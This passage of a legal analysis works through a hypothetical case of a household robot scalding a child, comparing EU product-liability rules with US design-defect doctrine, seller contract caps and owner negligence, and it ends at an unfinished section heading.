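Several of these companies may be liable for the same injury. Article 12 of the 2024 Directive makes them jointly and severally liable, so the child can collect the full $60,000 from any one of them, though only once. If the model developer goes bankrupt, the remaining defendants bear the loss, not the child.

Article 14 then lets the company that paid seek money from the others under national law. If the robot maker pays the $60,000 and a court puts the model developer's share at 30%, the maker can recover $18,000. It may recover nothing if the developer was a small company, because a robot maker can agree by contract not to pursue a software supplier that was a micro or small enterprise when it put the software on the market. The EU defines a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets,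 counting linked companies. A start-up that later grows to 500 people keeps its protection for the software it supplied while small.

The agreement affects only the two companies that made it. The child could still sue the small supplier for the whole sum, and the supplier would have to seek a contribution from the robot maker.

Article 13 also protects the child, because a company's liability isn't reduced when somebody else's carelessness contributed to the harm. The maker therefore can't deduct a share for the owner who told the robot to hurry. In many American states, however, the jury divides the blame and a defendant pays only its own share of at least some losses. In both systems, carelessness by the injured person can reduce the award.

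### The owner

An owner who only uses the robot at home is not a manufacturer, importer or seller, so the 2024 Directive gives the child no claim against the owner. Any claim against the owner has to rest on negligence under national or state law. The child must show that a reasonable person would have acted differently with a young visitor in the house, and that this would have prevented the scald.

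An owner can be careless in instructing the robot, for instance by ordering it to carry boiling water through a room where children are playing. An owner can also be careless in supervising or maintaining it, perhaps by leaving a camera covered in flour. The maker's instructions will affect what counts as reasonable care. According to Hill Dickinson's *Humanoid robots and the law* (2026), 1X restricts its robots' handling of heavy, sharp or hot objects. An owner who got around such a restriction would have little defence. But if the maker had advertised the robot for making tea, the owner could reply that it was doing what it was sold to do.

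Continuous supervision is a lot to ask of owners, who buy these robots to free up their time. A court will probably expect an owner to take more care when the robot is handling a kettle near a six-year-old than when it is handling towels near an adult. Owners who pilot the robot themselves are a simpler case, and courts will judge them much as they judge drivers.

The claim that the owner is liable for telling the robot to hurry is weakest on causation. The child's lawyer would have to show that the instruction changed how the robot moved. If the robot took the same path at the same speed as usual, the instruction made no difference, even if it was unwise.

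In Europe, these negligence rules vary by country. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made such claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers are split over whether to bring the rules back.

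### What the sellers' contracts try to do

Robot sellers use contracts to limit what they pay and to move responsibility to the buyer. Three published sets of terms show how far they go:

| Seller and product | Most the seller will pay | Claims the buyer must cover | Where disputes go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1X, NEO pre-order | The deposit, $200 | None | Courts in Santa Clara County, California |
| Hello Robot, Stretch 4 | The price paid | Those arising from the buyer's acts or omissions | Arbitration in Martinez, California |
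| Menlo Research, Asimov 1 humanoid kit | The order total | Any injury the robot causes while the buyer owns or controls it | Mediation, then arbitration, in Singapore |

Of the three robots discussed here, only 1X's NEO is meant for homes. Hello Robot's *Terms of Sale* restrict the Stretch 4 to developers working outside homes, and Menlo Research's *Sale Agreement* (2026) describes the Asimov 1 as a research kit. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) govern the reservation, and buyers have to accept separate terms of sale when they purchase the robot, so the $200 cap is not necessarily 1X's final position on injuries.

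Article 15 of the EU's 2024 Directive prevents a company from limiting or excluding its liability to the injured person under the Directive by contract. National law can't cap that liability either. The disclaimer on Legit's site, under which the user "assumes full responsibility", is therefore no defence to a product-liability claim under the new rules. Article 15 does not cover negligence claims, such as one against an operator's employer, so other national and EU rules on unfair terms decide whether a waiver of those claims is valid.

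No single rule in American law voids caps on compensation for injuries, but these caps are weaker than they look. The Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted, presumes that a limit on damages for personal injury from consumer goods is too unfair to enforce. Under the Restatement, no waiver by a buyer reduces a product-liability claim for an injury from a new product. Courts are more likely to enforce a cap on compensation for property damage, such as a ruined floor, than for an injury, such as a burn. They might also be more willing to enforce a waiver covering careless remote operation than one covering the robot itself, because many states enforce waivers for services such as gyms. Even an invalid cap can protect the seller if an injured buyer reads it and decides not to make a claim.

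Arbitration clauses are harder for American buyers to escape because federal law generally requires courts to enforce them. A private arbitrator then decides the dispute instead of a judge or jury, and the decision is very difficult to appeal. The buyer may also have to travel or pay for a hearing far from home.

An injured guest has usually not agreed to these terms. Unitree's disclaimer for its robot dogs treats anyone who uses the product as having accepted its terms, but a child who is just in the room has not used it. American courts sometimes hold people to an arbitration clause they never signed, for example when they sue under the contract that contains it. A guest can normally avoid this by suing for a defective product or negligence.

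Menlo Research's terms require the buyer to cover the company's losses and legal fees from any injury the robot causes while under the buyer's control, and the cap on liability does not limit this obligation. If the kettle robot's lease had such a clause, the maker could pay the injured child $60,000 and then demand that money from the host family. Article 15 doesn't clearly prevent this, because it protects the injured person and the family was not injured. A court might still refuse to enforce the clause against a consumer, particularly if the robot was defective.

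### Choosing defendants in the kettle case

The child's lawyer would probably sue the maker and the owner, and add the model developer if early evidence pointed to the original model. The owner may have less money than either company, though Stewart thinks homeowner's insurance might cover a visitor's injury. The table covers an accident in the European Union involving a robot that reached the market after 8 December 2026.

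| Defendant | Ground | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | Strict liability for a defective robot, including its software and the update | Showing a defect when the fleet met its safety budget |
| Model developer | Strict liability for a defective component | The maker's fine-tuning may have caused the flaw |
| Importer or EU representative | Strict liability alongside a maker outside the Union | The same need to show a defect |
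| Warehouse service | The same, if there is no importer or representative | Most large makers will have one |
| Shop or marketplace | Failure to name a supplier within a month | A prompt answer ends the claim |
| Remote-operation company | Employer's liability for a careless operator, or a defective related service | Nothing suggests that anyone was steering or watching |
| Owner | Negligence in telling the robot to hurry near a child | Showing that the instruction changed what the robot did |

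## Showing a defect under the European Union's product liability directive

The child's lawyer in the kettle case can name several defendants, but every claim under the European Union's 2024 Directive fails unless the robot was defective. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. No court has applied this test yet, because the Directive's rules are only now taking effect.

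### How software became a product

The 1985 directive defined a product as any movable item, plus electricity. A robot clearly qualified, along with the software inside it. Lawyers disagreed about whether software that customers downloaded or used over the internet also qualified, because it did not come on a physical object. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, added to the doubt in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on painful joints for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice injured her foot. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, partly because the directive did not cover services.

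The 2024 Directive settles the question by listing software as a product in its own right, even when customers only subscribe to it.

Information is still not a product under the Directive. The Bundestag's *Anlagenkonvolut zum Wortprotokoll der 31. Sitzung vom 13. April 2026* (2026) collects expert statements on the German implementing law. In it, Gerhard Wagner, a law professor at Humboldt University in Berlin, takes the view that grossly wrong medical advice from a chatbot therefore falls outside product liability, even if it damages someone's health. Similarly, if a talking robot tells a parent to put butter on a burn, the Directive probably gives no claim for the advice, but it does apply if the robot spills the water that causes the burn.

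### What harm the Directive covers

Article 6 covers death and personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, which the recitals describe as harm that affects a person's general health and could require treatment. A diagnosed anxiety disorder after the scald would therefore count, but a bad fright would not.

The Directive does not cover damage to the defective robot itself or to property used only for work. If the robot drops a laptop in the sink, the owner can claim for it if it is used both for work and privately. The rule for files is stricter, because the recitals exclude data used for work even in part. Christiane Wendehorst of the University of Vienna, who wrote an early reform proposal for the Directive, recommended that German law use the main purpose as the test instead.

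Under the old rules, claimants bore the first €500 of property damage. Januschewsky notes that the new Directive drops this deduction. The change matters for household robots because they will probably damage property far more often than they injure people. People cannot claim for privacy breaches under the Directive, so a family whose robot leaks video from the bedroom has to use data protection law.

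Compensation covers all financial losses from the injury, such as treatment and lost income. Each member state decides whether it also covers pain and suffering, and how much to award. The same scald could therefore lead to different awards in different countries, and Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), in a country-by-country survey of the new laws, expect this to influence where claimants sue.

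### The safety people are entitled to expect

Article 7 refers to "the safety that a person is entitled to expect". According to the recitals, this means the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, not the particular family. The standard is therefore the same for a couple who read the maker's injury statistics before leasing the robot and a parent who assumed that robots never make mistakes. A robot that leaves every towel crumpled isn't defective in this sense, because the test concerns safety, not usefulness.

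Article 7 requires a court to consider all relevant circumstances and lists nine, four of which are especially important for a learned robot.

Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. Household robots change mostly through updates that the maker trains centrally, and an update that adds a chore is a new feature. The recitals add that a maker who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. According to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 31* (2026), Martin Schmidt-Kessel of the University of Bayreuth said at the April hearing that while a maker keeps control of a self-learning system, it has to step in if the system develops in a dangerous direction. On this view, a maker who saw spills increase after an update could not safely wait for the next scheduled release.

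Reasonably foreseeable use includes some misuse. The recitals mention a machine user losing concentration and the predictable behavior of children. An owner telling a robot to hurry is highly foreseeable, as is a child running up to see what the robot is carrying. Removing the robot's speed limits with modified software would be much harder to call foreseeable.

Courts must also consider the needs of the product's intended users. A robot marketed to older people has to allow for slow reactions and fragile bones. This rule is harder to apply to the six-year-old in the kettle case, because a visitor who gives the robot no instructions is not really its user. That probably makes little difference, since visits from children are part of the foreseeable use of any product sold for the home.

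The last of the four is timing. A court normally applies the expectations of the day the product reached the market. If the maker kept control afterwards, the relevant day is when that control ended, and the ability to send updates counts as control. The kettle maker had sent an update 11 days before the scald and could have sent another, so a court would probably apply the expectations at the time of the accident. For a robot sold in 2027 that still receives updates in 2031, a court would apply the expectations of 2031. According to Wagner's Bundestag statement, a product is not defective for lacking safety technology that nobody had at the relevant time.

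It is less clear when a maker gives up control. A company that stops updating an old model but keeps a working connection to it would still have control under the definition. Wendehorst considers this definition one of the Directive's weak points. She also doubted that the German bill was compatible with the Directive, because the bill made timing a separate rule instead of one circumstance among many, which slightly changes who has to prove what. Schmidt-Kessel thought the bill was compatible.

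The other five circumstances are easier to apply:

| Circumstance | Application to the kettle robot |
|---|---|
| Presentation, design and instructions | Advertising that shows the robot making tea raises expectations |
| Effect of other products used with it | The robot should cope with ordinary kettles, including ones with loose lids |
| Safety requirements in law | A breach counts against the maker |
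| Recalls and other safety measures | A court can consider the fact that the maker withdrew the update, but this alone creates no presumption of a defect |
| Failure of a product meant to prevent damage | This fits a child-detection sensor sold as a safety accessory better than the robot itself |

Warnings are part of the product's presentation, but they are a limited defence. Under the recitals, a maker cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect, so printing "one injury per million operating hours" on the box would not protect the robot's maker.

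#### When a better robot comes along

Under Article 7(3), a product is not defective for the sole reason that a better one was released earlier or later. Suppose that a month after the accident, the maker of the kettle robot releases the policy that slows the robot near people. The release doesn't by itself prove that the old policy was defective, and neither does a competitor's gentler robot. Without this rule, makers would risk admitting a defect every time they improved a product.

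Because of the word "sole", the child's lawyer can still use the slower policy as evidence of what was possible, and a court can consider it together with other facts, such as the maker's knowledge that robots were spilling hot drinks.

### The safety the law requires

Three EU laws supply most of the required safety for a household robot, but not all of them apply yet:

| Law | Dates | Rule most relevant to a learned robot |
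|---|---|---|
| General Product Safety Regulation | Since 13 December 2024 | A consumer product may carry only the minimum risks compatible with its use |
| Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027; the 2006 Machinery Directive applies until then | A machine with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its defined task and area of movement |
| AI Act | Most rules since 2 August 2026; rules for high-risk systems in products come later | The provider must reduce risks until those that remain are acceptable |

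The General Product Safety Regulation applies where more specific laws do not. It requires makers to consider children, older people and any learning functions when they assess whether a product is safe.

The Machinery Regulation has the most detailed rules for learned behaviour. It requires that a maker be able to correct a self-evolving machine at any time. It also requires that the machine keep to a defined task, which will be difficult for a robot sold on its ability to attempt unplanned chores. But the Regulation may not cover every household robot. It exempts household appliances that fall under EU rules on electrical or radio equipment, and a maker could argue that this exempts a laundry robot with Wi-Fi. However, ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, has served as a European standard under the existing Machinery Directive, which suggests that such robots count as machinery.

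The AI Act's strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. A robot's network would count as high-risk mainly if it performs a safety function, such as detecting people, that requires approval by an outside body. The rules were originally due to apply to high-risk systems in products from 2 August 2027, but EU lawmakers have since backed a delay to 2 August 2028. A robot sold this winter does not have to meet these rules, so failing to meet them can't make it defective.

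None of the three laws sets a figure such as one injury per million hours, so staying within a safety budget does not by itself show that a maker complied with them.

The effect of breaking a safety law is unclear. Under Article 7, a robot that lacks the safety that the law requires is defective. Under Article 10, however, the breach creates only a presumption of a defect, which the maker can try to disprove. Wagner points out that the two articles contradict each other and expects the Court of Justice to decide. Wendehorst made a similar criticism at the Bundestag hearing. The difference would matter to a maker who broke a safety law but could prove that its robot was safe anyway.

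A robot that meets all legal requirements can still be defective, because the public may be entitled to expect more than the legal minimum. A maker can rely on legal requirements as a defence only if complying with them caused the defect.

### Judging the single act or the whole system

Suppose the kettle fleet has kept to one injury per million hours, the robot met every legal requirement and nobody can find a faulty part. The result then depends on whether the court compares the public's expectations with the movement that scalded the child or with how safely the policy behaves overall. The Directive doesn't settle this, and Wagner and Wendehorst don't address it directly in their written statements.

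#### The case for judging the act

Article 7 concerns the safety of "a product", and the product that injured the child was one particular robot. People do not expect a household robot to pour hot water over a child. Such accidents are rare, but the public at large does not think about the safety of kitchen appliances in terms of injuries per million hours.

Wagner notes that makers in Germany are already liable for rare manufacturing faults, even though no available quality control can eliminate them. The decision Wagner cites concerned a mineral-water bottle that burst. A robot maker also cannot reduce its error rate to zero, though its errors are spread over operating hours instead of bottles. It seems arbitrary to compensate someone injured by a rare flawed bottle but not someone injured by a rare robot error.

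The recital on unexpected behaviour supports this view, since it ties liability to behaviour that causes harm and contains no exception for rare behaviour. Courts can use recitals to interpret a directive, but recitals cannot override its articles.

The comparison with the bottle is imperfect because a flawed bottle differs from the sound ones before it bursts, while nothing set the kettle robot apart from the rest of the fleet until it turned. If the flaw was in the shared network, the claim is about the design.

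Under Article 10, the claimant has to prove the defect as well as the damage and the link between them. That requirement would mean little if the damage were enough to prove the defect, because almost any injury could then count as one. Some accidents also happen even when the robot responds well. If a child runs out from behind a door and into the arm of a robot carrying water, the robot may spill it, but a careful adult might have spilled it too.

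A court that judges single acts therefore needs a standard for them, and the obvious one is what a careful person would have done with the kettle. But robots probably make different mistakes from people. A robot might prevent ten scalds that tired parents would have caused and cause one that any parent would have avoided. Under this standard, the maker is liable for that scald, and the court does not take the ten prevented scalds into account.

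#### The case for judging the system

A learned policy is a design, and most of the circumstances in Article 7 are features of a design, such as its technical characteristics and its ability to learn. Retraining the network to avoid this scald could make its other movements worse, so it makes sense to compare whole policies rather than ask whether this one movement could have been better.

Safety law also allows some risk. The General Product Safety Regulation permits minimum risks, and the AI Act lets a provider judge a remaining risk acceptable. It would be odd if the public were entitled to expect no accidents from a robot that these laws allow on the market.

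German courts have reasoned like this about automated safety equipment. In 2009 the Federal Court of Justice considered a car whose side airbags had inflated on a rough road without a collision. The misfire alone did not settle the case, so the court sent it back for evidence on whether a safer design had been technically possible and economically reasonable. The case fell under the 1985 directive, which had the same phrase about the safety a person is entitled to expect.

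This approach does not automatically protect the kettle maker, because the safety budget is the maker's own figure and a court would need an independent benchmark. The court could use the slower policy, under which the fleet would injure 20 people a year instead of 50. Article 7 does not mention cost, so it is uncertain how much it would matter whether the slower policy costs $25 or $40 per robot. The airbag decision suggests that German courts would consider the cost.

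The court would also have to choose which homes to count, because a fleet can meet its risk budget while its robots are far more dangerous in homes with small children. A court that looked only at the fleet average would excuse the danger in the claimant's home because the robots are safer in homes without children.

Even under a well-chosen benchmark, some injured people receive no compensation. If no available policy would have prevented the scald, the child bears the loss from a risk that other households accepted for their own convenience. The recitals describe liability without fault as the only adequate way to apportion the risks of modern production fairly, and this result is hard to reconcile with that aim.

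#### What the pacemaker ruling adds

The Court of Justice came closest to this question in *Boston Scientific* (2015). The company had warned doctors that a component in some of its pacemakers and implanted defibrillators could fail. German health insurers paid for operations to replace the devices and sued the company for the cost, without showing that the replaced devices were themselves faulty.

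The court held that if products in the same group or production series have a potential defect, any of them may be classified as defective without proof that the particular one has the defect, according to the ruling quoted in In Principle's *New criterion for evaluating product safety*. The court's reason, reproduced in the blog post *Don't skip a beat*, was the "abnormal potential for damage" of devices like these. The court also allowed compensation for replacement surgery where it was necessary to restore the patient's safety.

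Under the ruling, a raised risk shared by a whole group of products can count as a defect, which helps the child if the update made the robots more dangerous. At the old rate, the fleet would average 1.5 injuries in the 11 days after the update, and the chance of five or more would be only about 2%. If five people had been hurt in those 11 days, the child's lawyer could argue that every robot on the new version was defective, including the one with the kettle.

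The court decided that a raised group risk can be enough to show a defect, but it did not decide that a claimant always has to show a raised group risk. The ruling therefore leaves open whether a robot from a group with a normal risk can be defective. The devices in the case had not injured anyone by failing, so the court had no reason to consider a product that causes an injury although its group is as safe as expected.

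The case also involved implants that keep patients alive, for which the public expects exceptional safety. A robot that carries boiling water past children warrants high expectations too, but perhaps not as high. The recitals of the 2024 Directive extend the court's reasoning to products generally, though they refer to a production series in which someone has already proved one product defective. A software version seems equivalent to a production series, but no court has ruled that it is. Such a ruling would do little for owners whose robots have hurt nobody, because the Directive does not compensate them for the robot itself.

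#### A likely middle course

A court will probably look at how the robot deals with a particular hazard, rather than at the single movement alone or the average for the whole fleet. The recitals suggest this approach because they refer to the legitimate expectation that software is designed to prevent hazardous behaviour. In the kettle case the hazard is hot water near a child.

Under that approach, the maker of the robot carrying the kettle would probably lose despite meeting its budget. Children near hot water are an obvious hazard in a home, and the maker could have used a policy that slows the robot near people and prevents 60% of injuries. The maker would have a much better chance if the robot had slowed down, kept the kettle away from the child and spilled the water only because the child ran into it.

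The hardest cases would be those in which the robot made an obvious mistake that no available policy would have avoided. The maker should pay under the argument from bottles but not under the argument from airbags. Until the Court of Justice rules, national courts could reasonably decide for either side.

### Which countries are ready, and robots sold earlier

Lanphear and colleagues found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had written the Directive into national law by September, and that twelve other countries had drafts. They found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

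Germany had one of the more advanced drafts. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced a Bundestag vote for 8 October, and the governing coalition's press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), confirmed that the law had passed. The new German rules cover apps, other software and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria's public consultation ran until 12 November, which left less than four weeks for the rest of the process before the deadline.

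A claimant has a weaker position in a country that is late in putting the Directive into national law. A directive binds governments, not companies, so the claimant generally can't sue a robot maker on the text of the Directive alone. National courts have to interpret their existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and someone who loses money because the state was late may be able to sue the state. Austria's existing statute covers physical things, which is enough for a claim against the robot's maker but may not be enough for one against a separate company that supplied only the model.

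The 1985 directive still covers robots that first reached the EU market before 9 December, even if the injury happens years later. The date applies to each individual robot, so two identical robots could fall under different rules if a shop received one on 8 December and the other a day later. The new Directive originally covered products placed on the market "after 9 December", which left those placed on the day itself under neither directive. A correction in May 2026 brought them under the new Directive.

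An older robot may still come under the new rules if somebody substantially modifies it, because the recitals then treat it as a new product. A software update can be a substantial modification. Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, a modification is substantial only if it changes the robot's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and also creates or increases a hazard. Teaching a 2025 laundry robot to carry kettles would probably qualify, but fixing the way it grips socks would not.

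## Showing a design defect in an American court

American product liability is mostly state law, so the child's lawyer in the kettle case would face different rules in Texas than in California. In most states the lawyer also has to prove more than in Europe. The lawyer has to say what kind of defect the robot had and, if it was in the design, often has to describe a better design the maker could have used.

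### Whether software is a product

The Restatement (Third) defines a product as a tangible object that a business distributes for use or consumption, and it includes other things that are distributed and used in a similar way. A humanoid robot is clearly a product, and the software inside is part of it, just as engine software is part of a car. It is less clear whether a company that supplies only software, such as the developer whose model the kettle robot's maker fine-tuned, is supplying a product.

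In the leading case, Garcia v. Character Technologies, a mother sued after her teenage son became attached to a chatbot character and killed himself. The company argued that software cannot be a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the design claim. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the judge reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects" in the app. The ruling covers the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages. Claims about what the characters wrote could not proceed as product claims, according to the lawyers Berbari and Laws.

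The law professor Eric Goldman thinks this line is illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he would have limited product liability to physical goods. His objection is much weaker for robots. A robot expresses nothing when it swings a kettle into a child, so the free-speech problems behind his criticism hardly arise.

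The judge also let the mother argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component. Goldman fears that this would make anyone who offers a model for others to build on strictly liable for the result. But the judge relied partly on the mother's allegation that Google took a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. A developer that only publishes a model file could still argue that it did much less.

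The parties settled, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling. Other trial courts have taken a similar approach, including a federal court in Kansas in Doe v. Lyft (2024), a case about a ride-hailing app. In Nazario v. ByteDance, a New York trial court let product-liability and negligence claims over the design of an algorithm proceed, according to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026). Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes a trend towards judging software by its function and design. These are early rulings, though. A judge who refuses to dismiss a claim assumes the allegations are true and decides only that the case may continue.

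Congress could settle the question by statute. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, sponsored by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would class every AI system as a product and let injured people sue its developer in federal court. Two more senators signed on in March 2026, but PolicyRisk's *S2937* lists no roll-call vote on the bill. The only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated in August, was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent. The AI LEAD Act lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and it looks very unlikely to pass before then.

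Newer proposals are at an earlier stage, and for now courts still decide the question state by state. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a discussion draft that would give AI developers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Bills in Illinois, New York and other states would treat AI as a product, according to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*.

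### What the maker intended a trained network to be

According to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), American courts distinguish design defects and warning defects from manufacturing defects, which occur when a departure from the normal production process makes a product dangerous.

Stewart, the Los Angeles litigator, thinks failure to warn may be the easiest of these claims to bring against robot makers. In CLM he gives the example of a robot that cannot reliably tell a child from an adult. In the kettle case, a warning about this would have reached the owner, and the child would have depended on the owner to act on it. The Restatement (Third) also does not let a maker substitute a warning for a reasonably safe design.

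The choice between a design defect and a manufacturing defect matters more. Turner and Richardson (1999) pointed out in *Software Defect Classes and No-fault Liability* that liability for design defects rests on negligence, while liability for manufacturing defects is strict. If a manufacturing defect caused the scald, the child wins without any argument about safer designs or what they cost.

To decide whether the robot departed from its intended design, a court must first determine what the maker intended. The simplest answer is the file of numbers that the maker approved for release. On that view, a robot with an exact copy has no manufacturing defect, whatever it does. Only a fault such as a corrupted download or a bad chip would count. The kettle robot had the same numbers as the other 49,999 robots.

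The training plan could also count as the intended design. Suppose the maker meant to train on 10,000 recordings of children moving around kitchens, but a file error left them out. Every robot would then depart from the plan. Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* gives a similar example, in which the maker of a system for reading MRI scans promises that it will learn from human radiologists but accidentally leaves that feature out. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch 2025) argues more broadly for classifying inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. That classification fits an accidental gap better than a case where the maker knew it had few recordings of children and decided that collecting more would cost too much, because that decision is a design choice.

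Finally, a court could say that the maker intended the result, a kettle carried across the room without hurting anyone, so any scald departs from the design. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, explains why this reading suits software. A car maker intends an airbag to inflate when its sensors detect certain physical triggers, so an airbag that does this has not malfunctioned, even if a passenger still gets hurt. AI developers usually write a safety measure as a goal, such as "do not crash", so any crash falls short of what they intended.

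#### Treating a freak movement as a manufacturing defect

The main argument for doing so is that it would treat the child like someone hurt by a rare flawed bottle. The family cannot inspect a network any more than it can inspect glass, and the maker can spread the cost of injuries over the fleet. At $60,000 for each of 50 injuries, that is $60 per robot per year. Claimants would also avoid an expensive dispute about how the network works internally. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, opposes new statutes for AI but counts truly strict liability for physical injuries among the workable options existing law already offers.

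Geistfeld objects that the rule would work as a "perfection tax". A maker that gave its robot the goal of never spilling near people would pay for every spill, while a maker that left this goal out could argue that its robot had not departed from any goal. The law would thus penalize makers for adding a safety goal. A court could avoid this by judging the robot by the job it was sold to do, not by the goals in its code. All makers of kettle-carrying robots would then be in the same position. But the court would be applying a separate test, based on what buyers could expect instead of what the maker intended.

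The training-plan reading seems the most defensible, though it will rarely help. Robots also make freak movements after training that went exactly to plan, so most claims over a learned policy will have to be design claims. The U.S. Senate bill would also push claims toward design, because its definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors" and the selection of training data.

### Consumer expectations and risk against benefit

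The consumer-expectations test comes from section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, published in 1965. Under section 402A, a seller is liable for a product whose defective condition makes it unreasonably dangerous, which the official comments explain as more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Geistfeld wants courts to return to this test for AI. Under the test, an injury alone would not prove a malfunction, because consumers who have been adequately warned do not expect a product to remove all risk.

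The child's lawyer would argue that no ordinary consumer expects a household robot to pour hot water on a visitor. That is a good argument if the robot simply tipped the kettle over the child, but a weaker one if the child ran into the robot's path. Few people have lived with a humanoid, so the public has no settled view on how far the robot should stay from a running six-year-old. A review in Jotwell, a journal in which law professors recommend each other's work, similarly distinguishes malfunction cases, where consumers have clear and settled expectations, from other design cases. Warnings are also an awkward basis for expectations here, since the visiting child never read any.

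The risk-utility test does not require a court to guess what consumers expect. Under section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third), published in 1998, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The claimant does not have to build a prototype; an expert can testify that the maker could have adopted the alternative at the time of sale.

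California combines the two tests. In Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978), falling lumber struck a worker as he jumped from an unstable loader. The state's Supreme Court held that a claimant can show either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use, or that the design caused the injury. Under the second option, the maker then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. That option is much easier for a claimant than the Restatement's version, because the maker has the data about its own network and also bears the burden of proof.

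The same court narrowed the consumer expectations test in Soule v. General Motors (1994). A wheel of Soule's Camaro broke loose in a collision and crushed the floor into her ankles. The court held that consumer expectations can decide a case only if jurors can tell from ordinary experience that the design fell below minimum safety, as they could with a car that explodes at a stoplight. How a wheel should behave in a particular collision is a technical question, which jurors need experts and the risk-benefit test to judge. Jurors could probably rely on ordinary experience if a robot poured a kettle over a child who was standing still, but they would probably need experts and the risk-benefit test if it braked badly when a child appeared.

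Other states differ mainly on whether the claimant must produce an alternative design:

| State | How courts judge a design | Where the rule comes from |
|---|---|---|
| California | Consumer expectations, or risk against benefit with the burden on the maker | Barker and Soule |
| Florida | Consumer expectations or risk-utility | Aubin v. Union Carbide (2015) |
| Pennsylvania | Either test | Tincher v. Omega Flex (2014) |
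| Nevada | Consumer expectations; an alternative design is optional evidence | Ford v. Trejo (2017) |
| Iowa | The Restatement (Third), including the alternative design | Wright v. Brooke Group (2002) |
| Texas, Louisiana, Mississippi | The claimant must prove an alternative design | State statutes |

The risk-utility and consumer expectations tests differ less than their names suggest. According to the casebook *Product Liability Law in the Age of AI*, most courts have folded the risk-utility test into the consumer expectations framework. Peck predicts in the *Hastings Law Journal* that the requirement to prove an alternative design will not last long, because updates sent over the internet and hidden capabilities call for a standard based on reasonable expectations. Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi impose the requirement by statute, so judges there cannot simply drop it.

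### Finding a better design for a neural network

An article in CLM argues that design-defect analysis assumes somebody can explain how a product works and why it failed, and that nobody can usefully do this for a trained model. This is a problem for a claimant who wants to tell a jury why the robot turned. It matters less under the alternative-design test, which compares two products, because an expert can show that one policy scalds fewer people than another without explaining how either works.

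#### Retraining the policy

The most direct alternative design is a network trained on more examples of children, or with a higher penalty for moving hot objects near people. To prove the benefit, the expert would run both networks through thousands of simulated kitchens, including a reconstruction of the accident. Proving it through real-world testing is not feasible. The expert would need about 29 million hours with each network to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 1 and 0.4 injuries per million hours, and roughly 40 people would be hurt during the test.

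Brookings notes that retraining can improve a network's performance in some cases and worsen it in others, so the maker's lawyer will ask whether the retrained network drops more knives. The expert therefore has to test the network on ordinary chores as well as on the accident, which takes access to the maker's simulator and a lot of computing.

In the kettle case, an alternative design is easier to find. The maker had updated the robot 11 days earlier, so the previous version already existed and had worked in the same homes. If that version keeps the kettle away from the child in the reconstruction, the maker can't call it impractical and would have to show that the update prevented enough other harm to justify the change.

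#### Slowing down near people

A speed limit is easier to prove because much of the evidence is ordinary physics. When a container slows down, the surface of the liquid in it tilts, and the tangent of the angle equals the deceleration divided by gravity. A robot that stops from 1 metre per second in half a second tilts the water by about 11.5 degrees. Stopping from half that speed in the same time tilts it by about 5.8 degrees. Sloshing can roughly double both figures. An expert who knows how full the kettle was can work out whether the slower stop would have kept the water in.

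The maker's best reply is that a robot carrying hot water at half speed spends twice as long near people. It may also block a doorway, and an impatient owner may reach past it. A test with volunteers and cold water could measure fairly well how much these risks matter.

#### Adding a hard-coded guard

A guard gives clearer evidence than any other alternative design. It is a hard limit outside the network, for example one that keeps hot containers at least a metre from people. The expert can read the rule to the jury and run the guard on the recording of the accident to see whether it would have been triggered.

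If a guard stops a robot carrying a kettle whenever it detects a child, a false detection may make the robot stop hard and throw the water. The expert therefore has to count false alarms as well as accidents prevented. The expert also has to say whether the guard would hold the robot still, back it away or make it put the kettle down, because the choice matters a great deal and saying only that the maker "should have added a guard" doesn't describe a design.

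#### Refusing hot liquids

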